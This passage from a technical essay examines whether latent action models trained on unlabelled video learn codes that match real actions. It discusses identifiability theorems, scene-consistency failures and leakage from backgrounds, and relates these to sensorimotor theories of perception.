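These results are compatible with Tang and colleagues' success with robots, since a code can be useful without recording actions faithfully. But they mean that reversal within the model is a poor substitute for Poincaré's criterion. Poincaré required the perceiver's own movement to cancel a change that the perceiver hadn't made. In the published checks, one inferred change cancels another, and the cat may have caused both.

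### What a forward model could capture

How much this matters depends on the kind of sensorimotor contingency. Buhrmann and colleagues distinguish four kinds, each of which depends on something more about the agent than the one before.

| Kind | What it depends on | What a forward model could learn from video |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor environment | Body and surroundings | The visible part, if the codes match the controls |
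| Sensorimotor habitat | Also the agent's internal activity | Parts of the filmed agents' paths, but none of its own |
| Sensorimotor coordination | Also a task | Visible patterns that served somebody else's task |
| Sensorimotor strategy | Also standards such as speed or accuracy | Traces of other people's preferences |

Judging how soft a sponge is by squeezing it involves all four. The sensorimotor environment includes the rise in pressure on the skin as the fingers close. The habitat contains the movements a particular person actually makes, such as squeezing until the sponge resists and then letting go. That pattern becomes a coordination when the person uses it to tell soft sponges from hard ones. It becomes a strategy when a worker who sorts thousands of sponges settles on the quickest reliable squeeze.

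A forward model trained on videos of hands could learn how a sponge bulges as fingers close on it. This is part of the sensorimotor environment, although the pressure and effort of squeezing are missing. The model might also learn the rhythm of the squeezing. That rhythm can be a coordination for the person in the video, but it would only be a predictable pattern for the model, because the model wouldn't be squeezing the sponge to find anything out.

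The first kind alone can leave out a lot. Buhrmann and colleagues simulated an agent that moves along a line and senses the height of bell-shaped bumps with a single sensor. They used an evolutionary algorithm to shape its small neural network until the agent approached narrow bumps and avoided wide ones. They then mapped how the sensor signal changed for every position and speed. The maps for narrow and wide bumps had similar shapes and couldn't by themselves explain how the agent told the bumps apart. The explanation also required the agent's internal activity, which made it swing back and forth across a narrow bump but drift away from a wide one.

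A forward model with perfect codes would have such a map. The map might be enough if mastery means command of the sensorimotor environment, but if mastery means the skill with which the agent tells the bumps apart, the map only describes the environment in which an agent could exercise that skill. O'Regan and Noë's definition and most of their examples fit the first reading, but their talk of exploration and being "tuned to" the contingencies fits the second.

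### Critics of the strong view

On the strong view, self-movement is part of perception, so a creature that had never moved could not perceive. Jesse Prinz, in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception* (2006), argues that the evidence supports only a weaker claim, that movement may help perception develop and may change what people perceive. He objects that a cause of perception need not be part of it. This weakens the case from the kitten and camera experiments, because they compare how perceivers learned and don't show that what they learned has to be sensorimotor.

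Kenneth Aizawa raises a different problem in *Understanding the Embodiment of Perception* (2007). Some people have been awake while completely paralysed, including their eyes, by drugs that block the signals from nerves to muscles. They report afterwards that they could still hear and feel what was going on. Noë's reply that paralysed people can usually move their eyes and head doesn't apply to these patients. The rest of his reply still might, because they presumably keep their practical understanding of what movement would do.

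In *Sensorimotor Chauvinism?* (2001), a commentary on O'Regan and Noë, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio question the theory's implication that every difference in sensorimotor contingencies brings a difference in visual experience. Two people whose eyes move at slightly different speeds have slightly different contingencies, but it would be odd to insist that the world must look different to them. They charge the theory with chauvinism for tying experience to the fine details of a particular kind of body without a good reason.

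A defender of sensorimotor theory can answer that the only contingencies that matter are those coarse enough to affect what the perceiver can do or notice. This makes the theory more plausible and also easier for machines to satisfy. A latent action model wouldn't fail merely because its eight codes are cruder than a hand's movements, or because it merges commands that have the same visible result. But this answer doesn't address the separate objection that the codes aren't the model's own actions.

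### The weaker reading

The replies to Prinz and Aizawa both lead towards a weaker version of the theory, in which perceivers need to know what would happen if they moved but don't need to be moving. This version explains why paralysed patients can still perceive, and why a trained user of Bach-y-Rita's chair could react to a zoom that someone else operated. It is also much closer to what a forward model does when it predicts the result of an action that hasn't been taken.

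But the weaker reading still refers to a particular perceiver. *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach* describes a perceptual situation as consisting of what the agent is currently doing and what the situation makes possible for that agent, given its skills. A paralysed patient who looks at the square window knows how its appearance would change if she herself stepped to the left, whereas a forward model can at best predict how the image would change if the camera moved to the left. Nothing during training would count as the model stepping left, so its knowledge has the right form but isn't about any movement the model could make.

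A defender of the model can reply that this difference is small, since the patient's knowledge would be just as accurate if it had come from watching. Noë's claim about learning is meant to rule out this reply. The available cases can't settle the matter, because Aizawa's patients had moved all their lives before the drug took effect, and even the passive kittens could move their eyes. The human equivalent of a latent action model would be someone completely paralysed since before birth, eyes included, who had seen the world only through a camera on another person's head.

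## Whether video alone fixes what each code means

A watcher can know as much about the effects of movement as a mover only if the footage contains enough information to work out what the movements were. For latent action models, this means the true actions must be identifiable, so that the data and the training objective determine them up to the arbitrary names of the codes. Perfect prediction doesn't guarantee this. On the five-cell strip, eight assignments of codes predicted every frame correctly, but in six of them a code changed its meaning from one cell to another.

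### Three requirements

Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, appears to have been the first to treat the problem formally. In Lachapelle's setting, an agent picks an action *a* from a fixed list, and the next frame follows from the present frame and the action by a fixed rule, *o′* = *g*(*o*, *a*). The inverse model sees only the frames, so when the agent takes action *a* in state *o*, the code is

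*v*(*o*, *a*) = inverse(*o*, *g*(*o*, *a*))

Lachapelle sets three requirements for *v*.

- Determinism: the same action in the same state always gets the same code.
- Disentanglement: an action has the same code in every state, so *v*(*o*, *a*) = *v*(*a*).
- Informativeness: different actions have different codes, so *v*(*a*₁) ≠ *v*(*a*₂) whenever *a*₁ ≠ *a*₂.

Suppose a robot can move left or right. In one state, code 1 means left and code 2 means right, but in another state the meanings are swapped. The codes still distinguish the two actions in each state, but disentanglement fails, and anyone who picks code 1 has to look at the scene to know which way the robot will go.

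If the codes meet all three requirements, one short list is enough to translate them into actions in every state. Lachapelle expects a decoder to need more labelled examples if the codes' meaning depends on the state.

### The theorem

In Lachapelle's version of the training objective, the inverse model outputs a probability for each code and pays a penalty for being undecided:

average of [ ‖*o′* − forward(*o*, *z*)‖² + β × entropy of *z* ]

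The entropy is zero when one code has a probability of 1, and it is largest when all codes are equally likely. Suppose that there are at least as many codes as actions, that the data are unlimited, and that training finds the best possible pair of networks. Lachapelle proves that if the video also meets four assumptions, then for every combination of state and action that occurs in it,

inverse(*o*, *g*(*o*, *a*)) = *v*(*a*), with *v*(*a*₁) ≠ *v*(*a*₂) whenever *a*₁ ≠ *a*₂

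Under the theorem, each action has its own code, which is the same everywhere. The video determines everything about the actions except their names. *World Action Verifier* (2026), which uses the theorem as a step in another proof, describes the result as recovery up to a fixed relabelling.

The four assumptions are that the rule *g* is continuous, that different actions have different effects, that the states in which the agent takes a given action form a connected set, and that the sets for any two actions overlap. The proof is easiest to follow on a strip without cells, where the sprite can stand anywhere between 0 and 10 and each step moves it by 1. At every starting point, the inverse model gives code A to a left step with some probability, which the entropy penalty drives to 0 or 1. Because both the game and the inverse model are continuous, this probability can't jump as the starting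 point moves along the strip, so it must be 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere. If a left step from 3 has code A, a left step from 7 does too.

Now suppose A were also the code for a right step. At 5, where the player sometimes goes left and sometimes right, the forward model would have to predict both 4 and 6 from identical inputs. It would sometimes be wrong, so it wouldn't be the best possible model.

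### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem starts from a world in which the present frame and the action fix the next frame. Few recordings outside games come close to this, since leaves, passers-by and shaking cameras also change the picture. Even LAPO's games with scrolling views break the assumption. Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, write the change in the physical state as a function *F* of the state *s*, the agent's action *a* and everything uncontrolled, ξ. They point out that different combinations can have the same result:

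*F*(*s*, *a*, ξ) = *F*(*s*, *a′*, ξ′)

A boat may move left because its rower pulled on an oar or because the current carried it, and if the oar is out of shot, the video doesn't show which. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model trained without labels should aim to summarise the visible effects, and a small amount of labelled data should then connect that summary to actions. If the uncontrolled changes are large and organised, the linear analysis suggests that the code will record them first.

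Continuity means that a slightly different starting state leads to a slightly different result. Smooth camera movement satisfies this, but collisions often don't. A ball that clips the edge of a table bounces, while one a centimetre higher flies past. A code could mean different things on the two sides of such a break.

The assumption of distinct effects is that no two actions lead to the same next frame in any state. It fails whenever the sprite stands against a wall on its left, because pressing "left" and pressing nothing then look the same. *CLAW* (2026) reports that in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, different commands can produce nearly indistinguishable transitions, and that the picture may change noticeably even when the command is to do nothing. When transitions look alike, the frames don't show which command was given, so some overlap between the codes for different commands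 is unavoidable.

The states where the agent takes an action are connected only if a gradual series of such states links every pair of them. If the player steps left only from points between 1 and 3 and between 7 and 9, left steps can have code A in one stretch and code B in the other. A collection of internet videos probably consists of many separate pieces, since no gradual series of frames leads from a kitchen to a racing game.

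The overlap assumption requires that, for any two actions, there is at least one state in which the agent sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. Drivers mostly accelerate at green lights and brake at red ones. If they never did anything else, one code could stand for both actions, because the forward model could predict the next frame from the color of the light.

Lachapelle also assumes a continuous inverse model. LAPO and Genie round to the nearest codebook entry, which isn't continuous, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. Lachapelle conjectures that this rounding could lead a model like LAPO to learn codes whose meanings change abruptly, even on video that meets every assumption. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model may learn consistent codes when some of them fail, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will on ordinary video.

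### A fully predictable player

The overlap assumption can fail completely if the player's choice always follows from the frame. Suppose the sprite always goes right when it starts between 1 and 4, always goes left when it starts between 6 and 9, and never starts anywhere else. The forward model can predict every step from the starting point alone. The inverse model can then output code A for both actions without causing any error. If it does, the codes carry no information about which action the player took, so informativeness fails.

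The gap between 4 and 6 matters in theory but hardly in practice. If the two stretches met at 5, a continuous forward model with only one code would have to switch there from predicting a step right to predicting a step left, which would unavoidably cause some error near 5. Using two codes would remove the error. But a neural network can make the switch over such a short distance that the error is negligible, so training would barely favor using the second code.

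### Using differences between demonstrators

*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) allows the same action to have different results by chance, but the learner also needs a record of who was acting in each clip.

Schur's example is a video of a television whose channel keeps changing. The set may be faulty, or someone out of shot may have a remote control. If the channel changes half the time, a viewer may be pressing a button that always works half the time. Another explanation is that the viewer presses the button half the time but it works only three times in four, and the set changes channel by itself one time in four when nobody presses. Both explanations predict the same footage, because ½ × ¾ + ½ × ¼ = ½. Schur uses these numbers to prove that a single demonstrator is not enough in general.

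With several known viewers, the chance that frame *o′* follows frame *o* when viewer *e* is watching is

*p*(*o′* | *o*, *e*) = Σ *p*(*o′* | *o*, *a*) π*ₑ*(*a* | *o*)

where the sum runs over the actions and π*ₑ*(*a* | *o*) is how often viewer *e* takes action *a* in that state. The effects of the actions are the same for everyone. If the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others, and viewers can affect the set only through what they do, their actions must account for the difference.

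Many combinations of effects and habits still fit the data. Schur chooses the one in which the actions' effects are as close together as the data allow. The proof shows that this choice is correct, up to renaming, if the demonstrators' habits are diverse enough and no action's effect is a combination of the other actions' effects.

The diversity condition is strict because it implies that, for every action in every state, at least one demonstrator never takes that action there. Suppose the set changes whenever a viewer presses the remote control's button, and only then. One viewer presses it 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent. Using Schur's rule, we would wrongly infer that the first viewer always presses a button that works 80 per cent of the time, and that the second never presses it while the set changes by itself 20 per cent of the time. With only two actions, the condition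 requires one viewer who always presses and another who never does.

Each state could still have its own renaming. If the states are connected and the effects vary continuously and stay distinct, Schur proves that a single renaming applies to all of them, and a few labelled actions are enough to identify it. If the states fall into separate pieces, each piece can have a different renaming. If two actions have the same effect, the method can recover only how often people took one or the other.

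This requires slightly more than video, although the name of the uploading account might be enough to identify the demonstrator. A bigger difficulty is that the demonstrator's identity must affect the next frame only through the action. That may hold for people playing the same game, but it is less likely for head-camera footage, because people with longer legs move the camera farther with each step.

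### Whether the leftover renaming matters

Neither theorem lets us recover the names of the actions. If the submarine footage met all the assumptions, the team that arrived after the dive could learn that one button turned the camera left and another raised it, and could predict the view after each press. They still wouldn't know where those buttons were on the control panel.

This does not weaken the argument from structure, which already allows for arbitrary names. Although there are 8! = 40,320 ways to match eight codes to eight buttons, anyone who can press the buttons can work out which code goes with which button by pressing seven of them once each and watching what happens.

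A renaming that varies between scenes causes much more trouble. With 20 separate scenes, someone might have to press seven buttons in each, or 140 in all, and what they learned in one scene wouldn't help in the next. If a code means left in the kitchen and right in the hall, no single law connects it to what happens on the screen. Lawfulness therefore requires each code to keep the same meaning across scenes, whatever the code is called.

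Neither theorem answers the sensorimotor theorist's objection about ownership, since both match codes to commands that somebody else issued.

### Inferring a code and choosing one

The theorems are about codes for changes that occurred. Anyone who acts with the codes has to choose one before anything happens, and the choice may lead to something that nobody recorded. Lachapelle's proof establishes that

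forward(*o*, *v*(*a*)) = *g*(*o*, *a*)

only for states in which someone in the video took action *a*. In other states, the training data don't constrain the prediction.

Suppose every player in the videos jumps on reaching a pit. One forward model predicts that a character who keeps walking will fall, and another predicts that the character will walk across the air. Both have zero error on the videos, and both can be paired with inverse models that label every jump correctly. We could find out which forward model is right from a single video of a player walking into the pit, but not from any number of videos of players jumping.

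A network may predict the outcome correctly because its training videos show characters falling from other ledges. That prediction is a generalisation from different situations, so it needs testing. Schur's theorem avoids the problem because its conditions guarantee that in every state some demonstrator takes each action.

### Genie's controllability score

Bruce and colleagues' controllability score for Genie, which measures how much the codes alter the video, does not test this kind of prediction. To calculate it, Bruce and colleagues infer the codes from a real clip and generate the clip again from those codes. They then generate another version from randomly chosen codes. After four steps, they compare both versions with the real frame *x*:

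score = PSNR(*x*, version from inferred codes) − PSNR(*x*, version from random codes)

PSNR measures the similarity of two images in decibels, and it rises by 10 when the squared error falls to a tenth.

On platform games, the variant whose inverse model takes pixels as input scored 1.91, and the variant that takes tokens scored 1.33. The random codes therefore increased the squared error by about 55 per cent in the pixel variant and 36 per cent in the token variant. On robot videos, the pixel variant scored 2.07 and the token variant scored 1.65. The token variant's platform videos were slightly more realistic by a standard measure, so a model can generate more realistic video even when its codes have less influence on that video.

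The score compares the random-code version only with what happened after the real action, because the clip doesn't show what would have happened after a different one. A model that turned the screen black whenever it received the wrong code would score very well. To test whether the effects are right, a researcher could save a game at some moment, press a different button, and compare the resulting frame with the model's prediction.

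### Evidence on stability across scenes

The duplicated clusters in LAPO's codes, such as the four for each button in BigFish, are a mild failure of disentanglement, since the clusters for different buttons remain separate. Schmidt and Jiang found duplicates both in games that show the whole level and in games that show only part of it, so hidden scenery can't be the only cause. Removing quantisation made the pattern more fragmented. Quantisation therefore seems to encourage consistent codes in practice, though Lachapelle suspects that it also allows their meanings to change abruptly.

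Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Olaf-World*, prove that the usual objective doesn't require consistency between scenes at all. For each scene *c*, take any reversible recoding *G*_c. Let the inverse model output *G*_c(*z*) instead of *z*, and let the forward model undo the recoding before it predicts. Every prediction stays the same, so the error does too. But a code from scene A, used in scene B, now has the effect of

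*G*_B⁻¹(*G*_A(*z*))

which is generally not the effect of *z*.

This doesn't contradict Lachapelle's theorem, which requires connected states and discrete codes. On a connected range of states, a discrete code can't change its meaning without a jump, while a continuous code can change gradually. For example, the direction that means "forward" could turn slightly with every change of scene. Lachapelle offers the theorem as an explanation of why discrete codes work well. Adding noise to a continuous code prevents most of these gradual changes, but Jiang and colleagues show that the numbers in the code can still swap positions or change sign between scenes.

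To fix this without action labels, they give all scenes a common reference. The frozen V-JEPA 2 network turns each frame of a clip into features, and the average change in these features from frame to frame gives the clip's overall direction of change. The inverse model's codes for the same clip are averaged and translated into the same feature space, and an extra training objective rewards the model when the two directions match. If walking forward changes the features similarly in a street and in a game, its codes should be similar too.

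Jiang and colleagues tested the codes on videos from a game engine with eight known commands, four for moving and four for turning the camera. They trained a simple classifier on codes from either first-person or third-person video to identify the command, then tested it on both views. The score gives each command equal weight, and a perfect score is 1.

| Trained on | Tested on | AdaWorld | Olaf-World |
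|---|---|---|---|
| First person | First person | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| First person | Third person | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Third person | Third person | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Third person | First person | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Olaf-World did better in every test, but its scores fell by about 0.2 when the viewpoint changed, more than AdaWorld's did. So only part of the extra information in its codes carried over. Much of the remaining confusion was between looking left and looking right, because these commands move a first-person view differently from a third-person one. A code can't stay the same for each of these commands and also for each kind of visual change.

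When Jiang and colleagues adapted Olaf-World to the first-person commands, the error in how far the camera turned in the generated video fell from 0.88 to 0.47 with about a minute of labelled video, and to 0.38 with two hours. This fits Schur's claim that a few labels can establish what each code means, although the adaptation also changed part of the video generator.

An outside test was less favourable to the alignment objective. Xie and colleagues added it to LAOM, an existing latent action model, and trained the model on simulated bodies in front of real video footage. The model matched a body to a very similar pose against a different background 37 per cent of the time with the alignment, down from 40 per cent without it. They also swapped a static background while leaving the movement unchanged. LAOM's codes changed by 0.28 on a normalised scale with or without the alignment, compared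 with 0.69 for LAPO's codes and 0.14 for those of their own model.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *DiLA*, try to keep the scene's appearance out of the codes. Their model separates each frame's features into structure, such as positions and shapes, and content, such as colours and textures. The inverse model receives only the change in structure, and the forward model predicts only the next structure. A decoder then adds the content to produce the next frame's full set of features. Another training objective makes the codes for a movement and its reversal point in opposite directions.

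The DiLA paper tests whether the codes transfer by inferring codes from one video, applying them to a second, inferring codes again from the result, and applying those to the first video. After this round trip, the visual error on a standard measure rises from 0.263 to 0.343. Without the separate content pathway, it rises from 0.344 to 0.451. DiLA's videos are clearly better, but the error rises by about 30 per cent in both cases, so the separate pathway seems to have improved the pictures more than the stability of the codes.

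A round trip also can't detect codes that swap meanings between scenes. Suppose code A means left in the first video and right in the second. A step left in the first video gets code A, which moves the character in the second video right. The inverse model labels that step A too, and A produces a step left in the first video. The error is zero even though the transfer failed. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues' proof, the second scene's recoding cancels out.

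Tests with known movements are more informative. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues shifted, resized and rotated images of objects absent from the training data, and could accurately recover the size of each change from the codes. They also used linear probes to predict robot controls in four unfamiliar sets of recordings. In all four, DiLA's codes gave lower errors than versions that used quantisation or noise. On the Push-T task, the error was 0.009, compared with 0.023 for quantised codes and 0.041 for noisy ones.

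### When the scene doesn't permit the action

Some revealing results come from applying codes where the original action would be impossible. When Zhang, Lyu and colleagues applied the code for walking forward to a scene with a wall ahead, the wall grew larger and blurrier, as if the camera were still approaching it. Applying a throwing motion to a robot arm with an empty gripper could make the gripper itself behave like the thrown object. Camera movement from navigation videos sometimes moved the robot's arm and sometimes changed the viewpoint, so the same code did not keep its meaning. In Olaf-World, when a transferred action would have caused a collision, the model sometimes altered or removed the obstacle.

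These codes have plenty of influence, but their effects are wrong. Someone who tries to walk through a wall stays where they are, and the view hardly changes. The code for "walking forward" is closer to a code for an expanding view, which usually results from walking forward, but not when a wall is in the way.

More varied video could correct the forward model's mistake about the pit, but it may not correct its mistake about the wall. Even if the training videos showed many people walking into walls, the inverse model would give these attempts the code for standing still, just as it would code a paralysed eye as an eye at rest. The forward model would therefore never receive the code for walking forward with a view of a wall directly ahead, unless something else in the video, such as moving legs or a jolt of the camera, revealed the attempt.

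## Whose changes the codes capture

A person who turns her head can usually tell that the room stayed where it was. A latent action model has no body, and the linear analysis predicts that its code will record the largest organised change, whoever caused it. That analysis used a deliberately simple model, but researchers have since run tests with deeper networks on simulated bodies, robots and ordinary internet video.

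The easiest form of the task is to tell an agent's movements from other changes, such as blowing leaves or a flickering light. It is harder to tell one agent's movements from another's when both are in view. An animal can also tell which of the agents it is.

### Four bodies in front of moving video

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, used four simulated bodies: a running cheetah, a two-legged runner, a one-legged hopper and a walking humanoid. An expert program controlled each body for 5,000 runs of 1,000 steps each. The researchers produced some images with a plain background and others with distractions, in which a natural video played behind the body, the camera shook and the body changed colour. They made the distractions as strong as possible while still allowing a program trained on all the expert's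 true actions to match the expert.

They judged the codes in two ways. First, they tested how well a linear probe could recover the expert's joint commands from the code. Second, as in LAPO, they trained a policy and, with a few labelled runs, a decoder, and used the two together to control the body. A control score of 1 means the policy and decoder did as well as a program trained on every action label.

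LAPO's quantised codes did badly even with a plain background. Removing the quantisation improved them greatly there but made almost no difference with distractions. In LAPO's original games, by contrast, removing it had made the resulting players worse. One likely reason for the difference is that a game has a few buttons, while a joint can receive any amount of force. Nikulin and colleagues also suspect that, more generally, a tight limit makes the inverse model capture a busy background more than the body, much as the one-number code captured the cat more than the sprite.

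They therefore enlarged the code from 128 numbers to 8,192, which improved the probe's results 2.5 times. Letting the inverse model compare frames up to ten steps apart had already doubled those results. They also had the forward model predict learned features instead of pixels, and stabilised training by randomly shifting, rotating and tilting the images. Together, the changes improved the codes eightfold by the probe's measure, almost to the level reached without distractions. They called the new model LAOM.

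Nikulin and colleagues justify the larger code by arguing that the inverse model can't tell the body's movements from noise, so the best it can do is record everything, including the action. This approach does not try to separate the two. The probe could find the action in the code only because it was trained on the true actions. The eightfold improvement is therefore good evidence that LAOM's codes contained the body's movements, but no evidence that the model distinguished them from the background.

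On control tasks, LAOM scored up to twice as high as LAPO, but only slightly higher than a program trained on the same few labelled runs without the unlabelled video. LAOM's policy had to predict thousands of numbers, many of which probably described the background.

Nikulin and colleagues then used the action labels earlier, while training the codes. The decoder already needed these labels, which covered up to 128 runs, or about 2.5 per cent of the data. An added objective trained the codes so that a linear readout could predict the true action. This raised control performance by a factor of 4.2 on average, to a score of 0.44. All the methods they compared had the same labels, so the gain came from using them to shape the codes. More than half of the gap to performance with full labelling remained.

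The labels also made small codes workable. Cutting the code from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16 per cent in the model with labels and by 63 per cent in the model without them. But the model with labels still retained information about the background, and a separate network could use its image features to reconstruct the video playing behind the body. An inverse model trained only to predict labelled actions did filter out the background, but it generalised less well to new backgrounds.

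Two details limit what these results show about learning from video alone. Nikulin and colleagues chose each model's settings by checking its codes against the true actions, which is impossible with unlabelled video, so the scores without labels are probably inflated. And when they trained the codes on three bodies and took labels only from the fourth, the result was no better than learning from the fourth body's labels alone.

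### How the surroundings get into the code

*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* gives a reason to expect such contamination. It describes each frame as a function of two things, the agent's own state *s* and the state of everything else, ξ:

*o* = *h*(*s*, ξ)

The change between frames then divides into the agent's part, *q*, and the rest, *e*:

*q* = *h*(*s′*, ξ) − *h*(*s*, ξ)

*e* = *h*(*s′*, ξ′) − *h*(*s′*, ξ)

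The two parts add up to *o′* − *o*, as in the linear analysis. But the division is partly a convention, even for someone who knows both causes, because it depends on which cause is counted first. Suppose a sprite moves from position 2 to position 3 while the camera's zoom doubles from 1 to 2. The sprite's place in the picture then goes from 2 × 1 = 2 to 3 × 2 = 6. Counting the sprite's move first gives *q* = 3 − 2 = 1 and *e* = 6 − 3 = 3. Counting the zoom first would make each part 2.

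The central argument is that the code in the best possible linear model must contain some exogenous information. The forward model receives only the earlier frame and the code, while the new state of the surroundings, ξ′, appears only in the later frame. If the code contained nothing about ξ′, the prediction would be the same whatever the surroundings did, and would be off by however much they changed. An inverse model that put some of that information into the code would let the same forward model predict more accurately.

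The proof requires the surroundings to affect the picture in every direction it can vary. The sprite and the cat don't meet this condition, because the cat changes only one of the frame's two numbers. That is why a one-number code could record a lively sprite and leave out a quieter cat. A shaking camera, by contrast, shifts everything in the picture, including the sprite, so a code for the sprite's apparent movement includes the shake.

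To look for this leak in a working system, the same paper tested LAPA, a latent action model built for robots, on pairs of robot videos. Each pair had a real video and a version in which a simulated robot of a different type replaced the real arm and made the same movements. LAPA inferred a code from the real arm's current frame and the simulated arm's next frame. Its forward model then used that code to predict the next frame from the real arm's current frame. If the code had recorded only the movement, the predicted frame would have shown the real arm in its new position.

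The prediction looked like the simulated arm instead. Its similarity to the true next frame was 7.3 decibels lower than in ordinary use, so its squared error was about 5.4 times as large. Its similarity to the simulated arm's next frame was only 1.9 decibels lower than when both input frames showed the simulated arm. The code had evidently carried over much of the simulated arm's appearance.

This is clear evidence that LAPA's codes can carry more than movement, but weaker evidence about what they carry in ordinary video, where one arm never turns into another. The arm's appearance changed between the frames of the swapped pair, and an inverse model trained to encode change would be expected to encode that. The leaked information was also about the agent's own appearance, so the test doesn't show whether the codes confuse the agent with a passer-by.

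Garrido and colleagues found less leakage in their own test, in which they joined unrelated clips to create abrupt cuts. The forward model could predict the first frame after a cut only if the code contained that frame. Prediction error at least doubled at the cuts for every type of code they tried. For their high-capacity sparse codes, it rose from 0.20 to 0.50 on a measure of visual difference. They concluded that none of their models could pass a whole frame through the code, although the larger codes let through a very rough version of the new scene.

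The two findings are compatible, because a code may have room for a new arm but not for a new street. What the models predict also seems to matter. LAPA predicts pixels, while Garrido and colleagues' models predict features from a frozen network. When *Why Latent Actions Fail* retrained LAPA's latent action model on a smaller set of robot videos, the model's predictions in the swap test were 0.7 decibels closer to the wrong arm than to the correct one. With frozen features as input, they were 3.4 decibels closer to the correct one.

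### Someone enters the room

Videos of simulated bodies and robot arms center on a single agent. Garrido and colleagues instead trained latent action models on a large collection of YouTube videos, where the person filming, the people filmed, cars and pets may all be moving, and no one body appears throughout.

Discrete codes did poorly on this material. The model's predictions stayed close to those of a model with no code, however many discrete codes it had. When a man walked into view, a model with discrete codes produced a moving blob, while models with continuous codes reproduced his entrance. The continuous models still got the colour of his shirt wrong, so their codes did not simply copy his appearance.

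The continuous codes also transferred between clips. Garrido and colleagues inferred codes from a video of a man moving left and applied them to a video of a flying ball. The ball stopped and moved left too. When they inferred codes from the altered ball video and applied them to the original video of the man, he moved left again.

In another example, a code taken from a video of one person walking was applied to a video of two people standing. Only the person closest to the walker's position in the frame began to move. The code seems to specify that whatever is at that position moves left. Garrido and colleagues explain that, without a common body, the videos share only the camera as a reference point, so the codes describe movements at places in the camera's view. If the two people had swapped places, the same code would presumably have moved the other one.

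The code for the man's entrance also transferred, and it is hard to say whose action it represents. For him, walking in is an action, and the resulting change in his view is reafference. But the camera didn't record what he saw, so the code doesn't describe that change. For someone sitting where the camera was, his arrival is exafference, and no movement of her own could cause it. The code therefore corresponds to something a person did, but it isn't a sensorimotor contingency for anyone in the room.

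The nearest match to a sensorimotor contingency is the link between the button someone presses while playing Genie and what changes on the screen. But a player with Garrido and colleagues' codes could turn a ball in mid-air, start a bystander walking and make a stranger come through the door. No single body could do all of that, so the codes are more like a list of changes that can happen in a scene than a list of actions one agent can perform.

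Garrido and colleagues use "action" broadly, to cover all these events. They want to capture what any agent does while leaving out noise such as leaves moving on a tree. However, their training objective favours people over leaves only when people account for more of the change, as they often do in everyday video. They suggest that movement is the broadest thing actions have in common, and that the next division would be between the camera wearer's actions and everyone else's. They offer this as a metaphor, not as a finding about the codes.

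### What the remedies supply

Engineers have proposed several ways to keep the codes from capturing changes the agent did not cause. Each helps in some tests, but they differ in how much information the designer gives the model about which changes belong to the agent.

Action labels are the most direct way to identify which changes the agent caused. In the retrained robot model, the probe's error in recovering the robot hand's movement fell from 0.42 to 0.12 with labels, but only to 0.32 with frozen features. Always guessing the average would score about 1. No version recovered the hand's rotation or grip better than guessing the average.

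Frozen features work by making some changes smaller. *Why Latent Actions Fail* shows that the average size of the exogenous change equals how often the surroundings change times how much the features shift when they do. Suppose the agent's moves have a variance of 1, and the background changes in half of all steps, with an average squared size of 8 in pixels per change. The background then contributes ½ × 8 = 4, more than the agent's 1, so a one-number code records the background. If the features reduce the size of each background change to 1 and leave the agent's moves as they were, the background contributes only 0.5 and the code records the agent's moves.

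The features in that experiment came from DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of images. Such features respond more to objects than to lighting and texture, and they probably suppress leaves more than they suppress people. They represent a stranger at the door well, and Garrido and colleagues' model, which used frozen features, captured his entrance.

Several viewpoints can remove changes that appear in only one view. The model infers a code *z̃* from one recording of an event and uses it to predict the next frame of another:

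*z̃* = inverse(*õ*, *õ′*)

*ô′* = forward(*o*, *z̃*)

If one camera shakes and the other doesn't, a code for the shake is useless in the second view, so training favours changes that the two recordings share. *Why Latent Actions Fail* proves that, in the linear case and with both sets of changes put on a common scale, the code keeps the directions in which the two recordings are most strongly correlated. But nothing in this method excludes a cat that walks past both cameras, because the cat appears in both recordings.

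Whoever prepares the training pairs therefore decides what counts as exogenous. In one experiment, a square moved around the top three rows of a small grid while the cells in the bottom row changed at random. The model learned to leave the bottom row out of its codes, but only because the experimenters had built each training pair from the same move with two different versions of that row.

Optical flow estimates how far each part of the picture has moved from one frame to the next. Training a code to predict it should reduce the influence of changing colours. In a test with the simulated cheetah, where the colours and viewpoint drifted but no video played in the background, adding optical flow as a prediction target raised the control score from 0.05 to 0.18. The other remedies scored about the same.

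A moving background has optical flow too. Xie and colleagues added flow prediction to LAOM's training on the hopper task with videos playing in the background. Predicting the flow of the whole picture raised the probe's error from 2.70 to 12.33. When they kept only the flow inside the hopper's outline, the error fell to 2.46. The outlines came from an image-segmentation program, but the researchers had to indicate what to outline by giving it a box and a point for each task.

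### A model that finds the body

Xie and colleagues' own model is the best evidence that such pointing may not be necessary. Its description of each frame has to distinguish that frame from its neighbours, so it can't cover only a motionless background. To deal with a moving background too, the training objective matches the description to small patches from anywhere in the frame. A tree that slides across the background looks much the same in neighbouring frames, so it doesn't help to identify the right frame as a bending leg does, because the leg's appearance changes.

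They checked this reasoning on 64 runs of the hopper. When they compared patches at the same place in two frames, the hopper changed more than the background in only 12 to 24 runs, depending on the time between frames. When each patch could match any place in the later frame, the hopper changed more in 58 or 59 runs. After training, the patch that best matched the model's description touched the hopper in 93 per cent of frames, although only 7 per cent of all patches touched it.

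They also measured how strongly the codes depended on the background by freezing it between two frames and recording how much the code changed, then doing the same for the body. The background's share of the combined response is below, next to the control scores from a decoder trained on 32 labelled runs. Both are averages over Nikulin and colleagues' four tasks.

| Model | Labels used to train the codes | Background's share | Control score |
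|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | None | 76% | 0.10 |
| LAOM | None | 40% | 0.18 |
| LAOM with labels | 2.6% of steps | 25% | 0.41 |
| Xie and colleagues' model | None | 9% | 0.37 |

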